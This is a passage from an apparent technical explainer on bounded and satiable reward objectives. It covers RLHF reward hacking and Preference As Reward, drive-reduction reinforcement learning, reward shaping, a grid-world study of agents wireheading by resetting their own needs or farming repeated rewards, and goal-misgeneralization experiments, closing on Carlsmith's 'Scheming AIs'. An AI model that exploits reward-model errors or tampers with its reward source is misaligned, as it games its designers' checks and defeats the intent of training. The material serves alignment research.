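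An estimate within the right range can still be wrong. Partway through training, the critic's estimates for unfinished proofs differed from the average final score by a mean of 0.21. Wen and colleagues reduced this error to 0.065 by averaging the critic's estimates over several continuations of the same proof.

### What an estimate near the limit means

An estimate near its upper limit means that the agent will probably do well if it keeps following its policy. When the proof critic outputs 0.9 for a half-finished proof, the model will probably get a high score if it finishes the proof and a low one if it stops there.

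To tell from a critic whether an agent has had enough, one has to compare its estimates for different actions, because the level of the estimate doesn't show it. An agent with ten safe coins is satiated whether it gets a reward of 1 for each of its first ten coins or a reward of 1 at every step on which it holds at least ten. At γ = 0.99, its remaining value is 0 in the first case and 100 in the second.

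Training can stop changing a policy that has reached the maximum return, because no action does better than the policy already does. The coin collector will then keep collecting coins even though it has stopped learning.

### Scores relative to a reference response

Some training methods compare each reward with a reference, which makes them look more like a thermostat. One such method is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model trained on people's preferences scores a language model's responses. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a form of reward hacking in which its scores rise while its responses get worse.

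Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, proposed a method called Preference As Reward. The reward model scores the new response, r, and a reference response to the same prompt, r_ref, which comes from the model before reinforcement learning. The reward for training is

sigmoid(r − r_ref) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

This is also the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response to a reference response. By default, the method averages this estimate over ten reference responses.

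A response gets a reward of 0.5 if it scores the same as the reference, 0.73 if it scores 1 point higher, 0.95 if it scores 3 points higher, and 0.993 if it scores 5 points higher. The reward always rises with the score but never exceeds 1. Far above the reference, it follows almost the same curve that Forethought recommends for an AI's wealth, because each further point shrinks the gap between the reward and 1 by a factor of about e.

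At the reference response, the reward is halfway to its ceiling and rises most steeply, so the reference isn't a setpoint. To make it one, a designer would have to reward the model for matching the reference's score and penalize it for scoring higher.

The reference changes how the model should treat risk. A response certain to score 2 points above the reference has a reward of 0.88. One with an even chance of scoring 0 or 6 points above it has an expected reward of 0.75, although its average score is higher. Below the reference, the riskier response has the higher expected reward. An even chance of scoring 0 or 6 points below has an expected reward of 0.25, compared with 0.12 for a certain 2 points below.

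Fu and colleagues tested Preference As Reward on Gemma2-2B, a small language model, using PPO for training. After one pass through the training data, another language model judged each trained model's responses against those of the model before reinforcement learning. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, the model trained with Preference As Reward won 71% of comparisons after a correction for length. The model trained on the original scores won 0.1%, which shows severe reward hacking.

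Clipping did no better in this test, with 0%. This may be because the clipping range ran from one standard deviation below the running average score to one above it, so the upper limit would rise as the model learned to get higher scores. Fu and colleagues got better results by capping the score at a constant, such as 5, and found that lower caps reduced reward hacking. With a cap of 5, a response that scores 8 earns no more than one that scores 5, apart from a small penalty for departing from the original model, so this objective is satiable within each response.

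In further tests with PPO, two larger models, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, collapsed when trained on the original scores, but not with Preference As Reward. Qwen3-4B-Base didn't collapse with either. The benefit was smaller for GRPO, which has no critic. This supports Fu and colleagues' view that bounded rewards help mainly by keeping the critic stable. Two of the researchers judged 200 responses and preferred the trained model's in 70% and 71.5% of cases, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

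The tests covered only dialogue. Preference As Reward did little to improve the best version of a model reached during training. Its main advantage was that the model stayed good for longer, so the researchers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

### Group averages and reward centering

GRPO, which Wen and colleagues describe as a standard algorithm for language models, has the model write several responses to the same question and subtracts their average reward from the reward of each. The difference is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

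If six of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.75, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. If only two are right, the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25. Many versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes its size but not its sign.

The average in GRPO is a baseline, a number that an algorithm subtracts from rewards to reduce random variation in training. A baseline that doesn't depend on the response doesn't change the average direction of training. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so the algorithm can't make them all more likely at once, and an equal push on every response cancels out.

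GRPO never penalises a response for scoring too high. If three responses score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the average is 0.7, and training favours the one with 0.8. A thermostat set to 0.7 would correct a score of 0.8 as strongly as a score of 0.6. As the model improves, the average rises, so a score of 0.7 may soon fall below it and have a negative advantage. If the model samples eight answers to a question and all are right, every advantage is 0, so training on them leaves the model unchanged and it continues to give right answers.

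Reward centering means subtracting the agent's average reward per step from every reward, as many average-reward methods do. The coin collector averages 1, so after the subtraction it gets 0 for collecting and −1 for waiting. At γ = 0.99, the value of always collecting falls from 100, the maximum, to 0, and the value of waiting for one step first falls from 99 to −1. The difference is still 1, so the agent behaves as before.

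As in those methods, the average follows what the agent earns, so it isn't a setpoint. Once the collector finds a way to get two coins per step, the average rises to 2, and going back to one coin gives a reward of −1.

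## Rewards paid for reducing a deviation

The temperature objectives compared earlier reward an agent at every step for how close the room is to 20°C. A designer can instead reward the change from one step to the next, so that the agent earns reward only when it brings the room closer. Both kinds of reward use the same setpoint, but with the second, the discount factor and the length of the episode determine whether a lasting deviation lowers the agent's return, and by how much.

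### Drive reduction

The idea comes from psychology. In 1943 Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce drives such as hunger and thirst. On this view, food rewards a hungry rat because it meets a need. Keramati and Gutkin turned this into a formula in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and developed it further in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other internal quantities within narrow ranges.

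The drive, D, is a single number that measures how far the present state is from the setpoint. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the regulated quantities and h₁*, h₂* are their setpoints, then

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m set the shape of the drive. The drive is the straight-line distance when n = m = 2, and the sum of the squared deviations when n = 2 and m = 1. The reward at step t is the fall in drive, D(t) − D(t + 1), which is negative if the drive rises.

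Suppose the drive is the square of a room's distance from 20°C and the room is at 16°C, so D = 16. Warming the room by one degree lowers the drive to 9 and earns 7. The next three degrees earn 5, 3 and 1. A fifth degree passes the setpoint and earns −1, and a sixth earns −3. An agent cooling a room from 24°C earns the same amounts. The reward for each degree of warming shrinks as the room approaches the setpoint from below, and is negative above it.

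An agent that holds the temperature at exactly 20°C receives no reward. It has a reason to stay there only because leaving would lower its total discounted reward, by an amount that depends on the discount factor.

### Adding up the rewards

In an episode of three steps, the discounted return is

(D(0) − D(1)) + γ(D(1) − D(2)) + γ²(D(2) − D(3))

D(1) occurs twice, once with a weight of −1 and once with a weight of γ, so together the two leave −(1 − γ)D(1). D(2) likewise leaves −γ(1 − γ)D(2). Only D(0) and D(3) have no partner. In an episode of T steps, the same cancellation gives

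return = D(0) − (1 − γ) × [D(1) + γD(2) + … + γᵀ⁻²D(T − 1)] − γᵀ⁻¹D(T)

The weights on D(1) to D(T) add up to 1, so the return is the starting deviation minus a weighted average of the later ones. Since a deviation can't be negative, the return can't exceed D(0), whatever the agent does and however long the episode lasts.

The table shows what an agent earns if its deviation starts at 10 and the task has no time limit. The last column is for a closely related reward, D(t) − γD(t + 1), which designers use to speed up learning.

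| What the agent does | Drive reduction, γ = 0.9 | Drive reduction, γ = 1 | D(t) − γD(t + 1), γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the deviation at once | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Waits three steps, then corrects it | 7.29 | 10 | 10 |
| Corrects it at once, then lets it return to 10 three steps later | 2.71 | 0 | 10 |
| Never corrects it | 0 | 0 | 10 |

### Discounting puts a price on delay

At γ = 0.9, an agent that waits three steps to receive its 10 units gets a discounted reward of 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. By the identity, it loses the other 2.71 because it spends three steps at a deviation of 10, with weights of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081.

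Keramati and Gutkin's theory centers on rewards for reducing a deviation from a setpoint. They proved that when the discount factor γ is below 1, a policy that maximizes the discounted sum of drive reductions also minimizes the discounted sum of deviations. Such an agent takes the shortest available path to the setpoint. If it has to accept one event that moves it closer to the setpoint and another that moves it further away, it prefers the helpful one first.

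The proof compares trajectories that end at the setpoint, where the last term of the identity is zero. The result also holds for a task that never ends, provided the drive is bounded, because discounting then shrinks the last term to zero. In a short episode that can end anywhere, the last deviation matters far more than the others. At γ = 0.99, it carries 83% of the weight in a 20-step episode but only about 0.2% in a 640-step one. An agent trained in short episodes therefore has little reason to hurry, as long as it reaches the setpoint by the end.

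The last term equals what the agent would lose if its final deviation continued forever. This removes one problem with termination. Under the plain distance penalty, an agent could gain by breaking the controls to end the episode. With drive reduction, it earns zero whether it stays 3 degrees off or ends the episode. It would still have a reason to end the episode if it expected the deviation to grow.

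With drive reduction, the total penalty for a lasting deviation doesn't grow with the horizon, but the value of most other rewards does. Suppose an agent at its setpoint can move to a place where its deviation is 10 and it can collect a coin worth 1 at every step. It loses 10 once, when it moves. The coins are worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, which is 5 at γ = 0.8 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so the agent stays at γ = 0.8 and leaves permanently at γ = 0.99. If it instead lost 10 at every step on which its deviation was 10, it would have a net loss of 9 per step after moving, so it would stay at any discount factor. A designer who adds drive reduction to a task reward and then raises γ can therefore make the agent more likely to leave its setpoint for the task reward.

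### Leaving the setpoint on purpose

An agent that looks ahead may move away from its setpoint to prepare for a disturbance. In an example from Keramati and Gutkin, an animal at its normal temperature notices a cue that it will soon be in a cold place, and it can shiver in advance to warm up.

Suppose cold will lower an animal's temperature by 4 degrees, the temperature will return to normal one step later, the drive is the squared deviation from normal, and γ = 0.9. If the animal does nothing, its rewards are 0, −16 and 16, which total −1.44 after discounting. If it first warms up by 2 degrees, the cold takes it from 2 degrees above normal to 2 degrees below, and its rewards of −4, 0 and 4 total −0.76 after discounting. Warming up by 4 degrees gives −1.6. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, for γ close to but below 1, the best response offsets half of the expected drop. Without discounting,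 all three responses total zero, so the animal has no reason to prefer any of them.

Keramati and Gutkin tested the theory against an experiment in which rats received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent that earned drive-reduction rewards learned the same response. A controller that reacts only to present deviations could not have produced this pattern, though the result doesn't prove that rats compute drive-reduction rewards.

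Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theory for current algorithms and note that its optimality result requires discounting. They also describe cases in which two regulated quantities affect each other. For example, a fever during an infection moves body temperature away from its setpoint but helps return the immune system to its normal state, so the path with the smallest total deviation includes a temporary increase in the temperature deviation. Since 2014, researchers have extended the method to neural networks that take camera images as input, simulated bodies that learn to move because they need food, and a real robot.

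### Without discounting, only the end counts

At γ = 1 every deviation between the start and the end cancels out, and the return is D(0) − D(T). Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk through hills on which each metre down earns a reward and each metre up brings an equal penalty, so the total depends only on the heights of the start and the finish. An agent that leaves a room at 5°C all winter and heats it to 20°C on the last day earns as much as one that heats it on the first day and keeps it warm. The first policy could kill a real animal, and Keramati and Gutkin warn that seeking these rewards without discounting may harm stability.

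If the drive is bounded, the average-reward criterion can't distinguish between policies. The total reward can't exceed a fixed size, so the average per step approaches zero under every policy as the number of steps grows.

A learner can nevertheless stay near the setpoint when the undiscounted return gives it no reason to. In another simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, agents started with no knowledge and could raise or lower an internal quantity by one unit at a time. One agent started 30 units from the setpoint and never went further than 40 units from it in a million trials. Agents with other settings, including one with no discounting, spread differently around the setpoint but still avoided extremes. They did so because each step away from the setpoint brings an immediate punishment, which makes the agent less likely to repeat that step in the same state.

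### The shaping form

If the reward is changed slightly to D(t) − γD(t + 1), the extra γ makes consecutive terms cancel completely, and the discounted return over T steps is D(0) − γᵀD(T). In an endless task with a bounded drive and γ below 1, the second term shrinks to zero, so every policy has the same return, D(0), and there is no objective left to optimize.

An agent that leaves a deviation of 10 unchanged receives 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that corrects the deviation at once receives 10 immediately and nothing afterwards. An agent that moves to the setpoint and back receives 10 and then −9, for a discounted total of 1.9, the same as it would get by waiting for two steps.

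This reward is a case of potential-based shaping, in which a designer assigns each state a number, its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the task reward. Here the potential is minus the drive. The method was a response to added rewards that had produced unintended behavior. In a well-known case from 1998, a learner rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal rode in loops and collected the reward repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several such failures to added rewards that did not come from a potential. They proved that potential-based rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to do this.

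Comparing the two formulas shows where the objective in drive reduction comes from:

D(t) − D(t + 1) = [D(t) − γD(t + 1)] − (1 − γ)D(t + 1)

The part in square brackets is the shaping reward, which gives every policy the same total. The preference for the setpoint comes entirely from the last term, a penalty of 1 − γ times the current deviation, or 1% of the deviation per step at γ = 0.99. Most of the reward for correcting a deviation therefore helps the agent learn without affecting which policy is best.

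Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains how a reward can help an agent learn without adding a goal. For several common algorithms, adding shaping rewards produces exactly the same updates as adding the potential to the learner's initial value estimates. The shaping gives the learner a better first guess, which experience can then correct.

The guarantee can fail if an episode can end at any deviation, because the term γᵀD(T) remains and the shaping reward favours policies that happen to end near the setpoint. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard solution, which is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. The agent then receives a final reward equal to its remaining deviation, so the shaping reward again totals D(0) for all policies. However, the shaping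 no longer favours a near miss. If only reaching the goal is rewarded, all finite attempts that miss it then have the same return, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out. To speed up learning, that paper instead keeps the potential at the end of an episode, which may change the best policy.

The classical guarantee also assumes a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that the sources of guidance in current systems often change during training. A designer who moves the setpoint partway through training can't rely on the original proof without checking that its conditions still hold.

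### Rewards that escape the cap

The limit of D(0) holds only if the reward follows the actual change in drive. According to Keramati and Gutkin, digestion takes hours, so an animal's brain rewards food according to the change it estimates from taste and smell. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water by mouth, but not for the same amount through a tube into the stomach, although both routes satisfied their thirst.

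An animal's estimate of how much food it has taken in can be wrong. Suppose an animal is 4 units below its setpoint and each sip of a calorie-free drink tastes like one unit of food. With a squared drive, the first sip earns a reward of 16 − 9 = 7. The internal state doesn't change, so the next sip earns 7 again. After three sips the animal has collected 21, more than the 16 it would earn by removing the whole deficit. Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharin this way, and they restrict their equivalence result to estimates that are right on average.

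They also modelled very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus T to the reward for each portion. With a squared drive and a portion of size K, the agent then treats each portion as if its setpoint were T/(2K) higher, which is 3 units for T = 6 and K = 1. In their simulation, agents with such food settled above the true setpoint and ate more in total.

The bonus also makes the undiscounted return unlimited, because each time the body uses up a portion and the agent replaces it, the changes in drive cancel out but the agent keeps the bonus. Like the agent that balances a pole on a cart, this agent keeps a level steady even though its total reward has no limit.

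### An agent that can reset its own needs

If an agent can change its needs directly, the cap still applies, because the drive really falls. The agent might therefore have little to gain from tampering. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested this in two small grid worlds from the MiniGrid collection. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Success earns almost 1 if it comes early and 0.1 at the last step.

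Metoyer added three needs, each a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step. The agent relieves them by finding new views, picking up objects and opening doors. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the identity limits the return from relief to 0.75 in every episode. The agent could observe its needs and its surroundings. Metoyer trained it with PPO at γ = 0.99 for 2 million steps, and repeated each training set-up with the same 20 seeds (random starting conditions) with and without tampering.

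In the tampering runs, one action did nothing except reset all three needs to zero. The agent earns the full 0.75 the first time it takes this action, at the start of an episode. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step, it earns only about 0.006 by taking the action again seven steps later.

An agent that fails the task can't earn more than 0.75 in total, so Metoyer checked whether succeeding would earn more. He searched for the shortest solution to 200 layouts of each task, then replayed it to measure its return with the needs included. At the settings with a reset action, the best successful route used the reset once or twice and earned at least 1.46 on every layout. Abandoning the task was therefore never the best policy on these layouts.

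The learners still abandoned it. The DoorKey runs used two rates at which the needs grew, each with and without advantage normalization. Advantage normalization is a common step in PPO that rescales the learner's estimates of how much better or worse each action was than expected.

| Task and setting | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, growth 1/160, normalization on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
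| DoorKey, growth 1/160, normalization off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, growth 1/40, normalization on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, growth 1/40, normalization off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, growth 1/160, normalization on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, 2 of 80 runs succeeded with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it. With normalization on, an agent that received no relief rewards solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Relief rewards therefore helped the agent learn when it had no reset action, but hindered learning when it had one.

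Metoyer calls this wireheading, a term for an agent's tampering with the source of its own reward, though the trained agents' choice of actions remained close to random. Entropy, a measure of that randomness, can't exceed 1.95 with seven actions, and its median in the four DoorKey settings was between 1.84 and 1.94. A random agent would press the reset on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6% and 10% of steps at the slower growth rate, and on 27% and 19% at the faster rate. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six.

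This haphazard behaviour was enough to keep the needs low. When Metoyer replayed the final policies, they collected 93% to 96% of the possible discounted return from relief, but their total return was less than half of what a good solution would have earned. Without discounting, relief adds up to the difference between the first and last drive, so the undiscounted return could show only that the needs were low when the episode ended.

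Metoyer offers the untested hypothesis that a nearly random policy already gets most of the available relief, so training mostly adjusts the timing of the presses, and the rare reward for reaching the goal has little influence. The training records fit this hypothesis. Half of the agents first reached the goal within about 27,000 steps, but only 7 of the 77 that reached it and later failed had partly learned to reach it before their success declined.

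### A price on tampering

A large enough penalty for each press got agents to solve the task. In DoorKey with slow growth and normalization on, a penalty of 0.01 raised the number of successful runs only from 1 to 3 of 20, but penalties of 0.1 and 1 both raised it to 20. At 0.1, seven of the agents still pressed at least once per episode on average, and learning was slower than without the reset action.

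Metoyer calculated the best policy in a smaller, simplified version of the task, where tampering stops being worthwhile at a penalty of about 0.011. This estimate may be roughly right for the learners too, since their behaviour changed between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1, but Metoyer tested no values in between. The penalty works in this experiment because the designer knows which action is the reset and can detect every press.

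### Repeating the same reward

Agents can also exploit relief without a reset, for example by dropping a key and picking it up again. Metoyer calls this farming and found that it depended on the task and the training method. In DoorKey with normalization on, it appeared in none of 20 runs when the needs grew by 1/160 per step, in 9 of 20 at 1/40 and in 18 of 20 at 1/30. At 1/20, agents still learned to farm even though the cap on the needs made it a losing strategy, with returns from relief between −1.54 and −1.27. Picking up the key kept one need low, but the other two rose to their maximum.

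With normalization off, no agent farmed the capped reward, but in the same conditions all 20 agents farmed a fixed bonus given for every repeat without limit, picking up objects about 297 times per episode. In KeyCorridor, the capped reward led to some repetition early in training, but no run ended in farming.

The growth of the needs also did not seem to help the agents learn. In DoorKey, agents whose needs grew by 1/160 per step first solved the task after a median of about 312,000 training steps, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew back. Metoyer concluded that the relief rewards had helped mainly because agents received one for the key and one for the door, both of which lie on the way to the goal.

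### Failed predictions and limits

Metoyer wrote down hypotheses before each main round of training, 23 in total, and 9 of them failed. One was a formula for predicting farming from the discount factor γ, the growth rate and the size of the reward. It implied that at most 2 of 10 agents would farm when γ was lowered to 0.95, but 7 did, as many as before. Metoyer also expected farming in KeyCorridor and found none, and expected only about 3 of 20 agents to succeed under a penalty of 0.1, but all 20 did. These errors are a reason to distrust any simple rule that predicts an agent's behaviour from the return it could get.

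The experiments cover two small tasks, one algorithm and essentially one set of training parameters. Metoyer didn't vary PPO's bonus for random behaviour, and that bonus could matter a great deal for policies that stay nearly random. The calculation that solving was optimal came after the experiments and applies to an agent that knows the full layout, while the trained agents saw only a small area in front of them. Because of a bug, the reward calculation also missed door openings during each training environment's first episode. The times at which Metoyer settled on the later predictions are self-reported.

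Within those limits, the study is good evidence that a cap on return can remove the incentive to neglect a task without preventing a learner from neglecting it. It is much weaker evidence about learned goals. The failed agents chose almost at random, so they may not have been pursuing satisfaction or any other goal. The successful agents' goals are also unclear, because in training the key and the door relieved their needs and also led to the task reward, and Metoyer did not separate the two to see which the agents would pursue. The design also could not have revealed a two-sided setpoint, because the target for each need was zero and no need could fall below it.

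## What training leaves undecided about the learned goal

It is uncertain what Metoyer's successful agents were pursuing, and it is also uncertain how much an agent wants and how far ahead it cares. Two goals that lead to the same actions in every training episode produce the same return, so the return can't determine which one the agent learns.

### Four goals with the same training record

Suppose the coin collector trains in a room that never holds more than ten coins. It gets a reward of 1 per coin, with no discount. Each episode ends when the agent picks up the last coin, or when a bell rings after ten minutes, which is always enough time to clear the room. An agent with any of the four goals below would pick up every coin and get the highest possible return. Their behaviour differs only when something changes. (The table assumes that the agent's coins are safe, so it needs no reserve.)

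| Goal | The bell rings after an hour, and new coins keep appearing | The room holds 20 coins | The agent has ten coins, nine minutes left and a coin press |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many coins as possible before the bell | Collects for the whole hour | Takes all 20 | Runs the press until the bell |
| As many coins as possible, for ever | Collects for the hour and prepares to go on afterwards | Takes all 20 | Runs the press, or spends the time enlarging it for later |
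| At least ten coins | Has no reason to go on after ten | Has no reason to take more than ten | Has no reason to run the press |
| Exactly ten coins | Stops at ten and gets rid of any extra | Takes ten and puts back an eleventh | Leaves the press alone unless it loses a coin |

Training covers the score u(x) for holding x coins only from x = 0 to x = 10, and all four scores rise over that range. Beyond ten coins, the score levels off for a satiable goal, falls for a goal with a setpoint, and keeps rising for an insatiable goal. Behavior in training therefore doesn't show whether the goal is satiable when coins are this scarce. The reward code may assign a reward of 1 to an eleventh coin, but this has no effect on training if the agent never finds one.

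If every training episode ends once the agent has ten coins, the agent never has to act after that point in training. Its behaviour then depends on how the network happens to generalize. It might hold on to the ten coins and replace any that it loses, stop acting, or continue looking for more.

Discounting also leaves part of the learned goal undecided. When a coin is always within reach, collecting at every step is the best policy at any γ below 1. An agent trained at γ = 0.9 could therefore have learned a goal with a much longer horizon. The two goals lead to different behavior in training only if the agent has to choose between earlier and later coins. The 20-step repair of the coin press is such a choice. At γ = 0.95 the repair lowers the discounted return, so training would discourage giving later coins their full weight.

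### Surpluses and longer episodes in experiments

Researchers use the term goal misgeneralization when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave an example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using a game called Keys and Chests. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. The surplus keys were useless, and fetching them lowered the agent's discounted return by delaying the chests.

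We would expect this behaviour from an agent whose goal is to collect keys without limit. But Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that other goals might also explain it. For example, the agent might have learned a habit of heading for keys first, without a goal for how many to collect.

Another of their games, CoinRun, shows that an agent's critic may not reveal its goal either. The agent had to reach a coin, which ended the episode, and in training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent usually still ran to the end and often missed it. They found that the critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the intended goal. A high value estimate for a state therefore doesn't show that the agent is steering toward it.

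Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) varied episode length in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agents got a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster. They could also pick up shields, which gave no reward but destroyed a monster on contact. One agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

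The agent never learned when it had enough shields because the short episodes kept it from experiencing a world without monsters, not because they taught it a deadline. Longer training episodes helped because they included time without monsters, and they might not have helped if the monsters had kept coming.

In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues gave an agent a reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. The agent learned continuously, without episodes. Early on it chopped so poorly that getting better at chopping always raised its reward. As it improved, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop only when at least seven trees were standing.

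The final policy kept the number of trees at about six to nine, although the reward had no target for trees. This resembled one-sided regulation, since the agent could cut trees but not plant them. The agent learned this behavior by experiencing both scarcity and abundance. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover from the mistake.

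A language model can similarly learn an unintended minimum. Shah and colleagues asked Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 and to ask the user for any unknown values. The ten examples in its prompt each had exactly two unknowns. The model handled one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none it asked needless questions such as "What's 6?". Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering. The examples were consistent with both that goal and asking only when necessary.

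Later work has tried to prevent or predict such errors. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average return can produce the wrong goal if situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare enough. The paper proposes minimizing the agent's largest expected regret, where regret is how much less the agent earns than it could have. Training that comes close to this minimum is provably robust to the problem. In experiments, which again included Keys and Chests, existing methods that approximate this objective did better than ordinary training but still sometimes produced the wrong goal.

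In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained some of them on a second object. They placed 108 agents in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object each agent reached first. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

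These tests show which object an agent prefers. Each episode ended when the agent reached an object, so the tests can't show whether it would have stayed there, stopped or gone on to the other one.

Apart from Keys and Chests, no known experiment from 2025 or 2026 trains an agent with one horizon, discount factor or supply of reward and then tests its goal under a different one. Metoyer varied the discount factor but trained new agents at the lower value. The four coin goals in the table therefore remain largely untested in current systems.

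### The span that training covers

An episode limit doesn't necessarily settle how far ahead an agent has reason to look, because "episode" has two meanings. Joe Carlsmith separates them in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report about the goals that AI systems might acquire in training. The intuitive episode is the unit that designers choose and name, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the span of time after an action over which training can punish an agent for ignoring the consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this span may be far shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because no update to the network can depend on what happens after training ends.

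The incentivized episode can differ from the intuitive one even in language models. They learn to predict one token at a time, so a designer could call each prediction an episode. But as Carlsmith points out, training also reinforces calculations at one token that help with later tokens, which makes the incentivized episode longer than a single prediction.

Designers can also reward an agent early for pursuing a distant goal. A grader might give a high score today to a business plan that seems likely to raise profits over ten years. Carlsmith still regards long-term profit as a goal beyond the episode, because the score comes before the profits and his definition excludes pressure that comes only from predictions of later events.

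That exclusion matters when a critic bootstraps at a time limit. Suppose an agent is trained this way to collect coins. If the critic has learned that the coin press is valuable, wrecking the press just before the time limit lowers the agent's estimated return. Training then favours agents that look after the press, even though they receive no coins from after the time limit in that episode.

Under discounting, training pressure weakens gradually as outcomes get further away in time. Training can therefore only weakly discourage an agent from ignoring the distant future or from making small sacrifices for it.

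### Learners that cooperated with their future selves

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a discount factor of zero makes training ignore the future. An agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The other player was the agent at the previous step.

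| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

At any step, defecting gives 0.5 more reward than cooperating but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. At γ = 0 only the current reward counts, so the best policy is to always defect. REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes well-rewarded actions more likely, learned to defect.

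The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated. A learner that switches to defecting gets 0.5 once and −0.5 at every later step, so it soon ranks below learners that kept cooperating. The ranking therefore includes the reward lost after defecting, which each learner's own updates leave out.

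A second REINFORCE loop also led to cooperation when it maximized total reward over several steps, but not when it considered only one. Population-based training could produce cooperation even with an interval of one step, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before and is now receiving the benefit.

Q-learning sometimes cooperated without any outer loop. In this experiment, the algorithm estimated the value of each action by averaging the rewards that had followed it, and it chose an action at random a tenth of the time. Because an agent's previous action was usually the same as its current one, an agent that mostly cooperated usually got 0 when it cooperated, and one that mostly defected usually got −0.5 when it defected. The averages mix the effects of the current and previous actions, so defecting can look no better than cooperating.

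This happened in 10 of 30 runs, and only when Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and began the game as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise, Q-learning always learned to defect.

They also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that when one learner cooperated, a different one benefited. Q-learning then no longer cooperated most of the time. Cooperation also fell greatly under population-based training, though with ten learners and an interval of one step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Moving the learners didn't work well in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation.

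Each policy in the game was a single number, the probability of defecting, so it would be a stretch to say the policies had goals. But the experiment shows that the discount factor alone doesn't determine the incentivized episode. A designer also has to check how the algorithm selects among learners and what its averages contain.

### Whether goals extend past the episode

If the incentivized episode ends at the bell, the main reason to expect the learned goal to end there too is that nothing after the bell affects training. Training creates no direct pressure to care about later coins, and it penalizes an agent that sacrifices present reward for them. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. If it spends the time writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it gets a low reward. Planning for the distant future can also waste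 effort that the model could have spent on the task.

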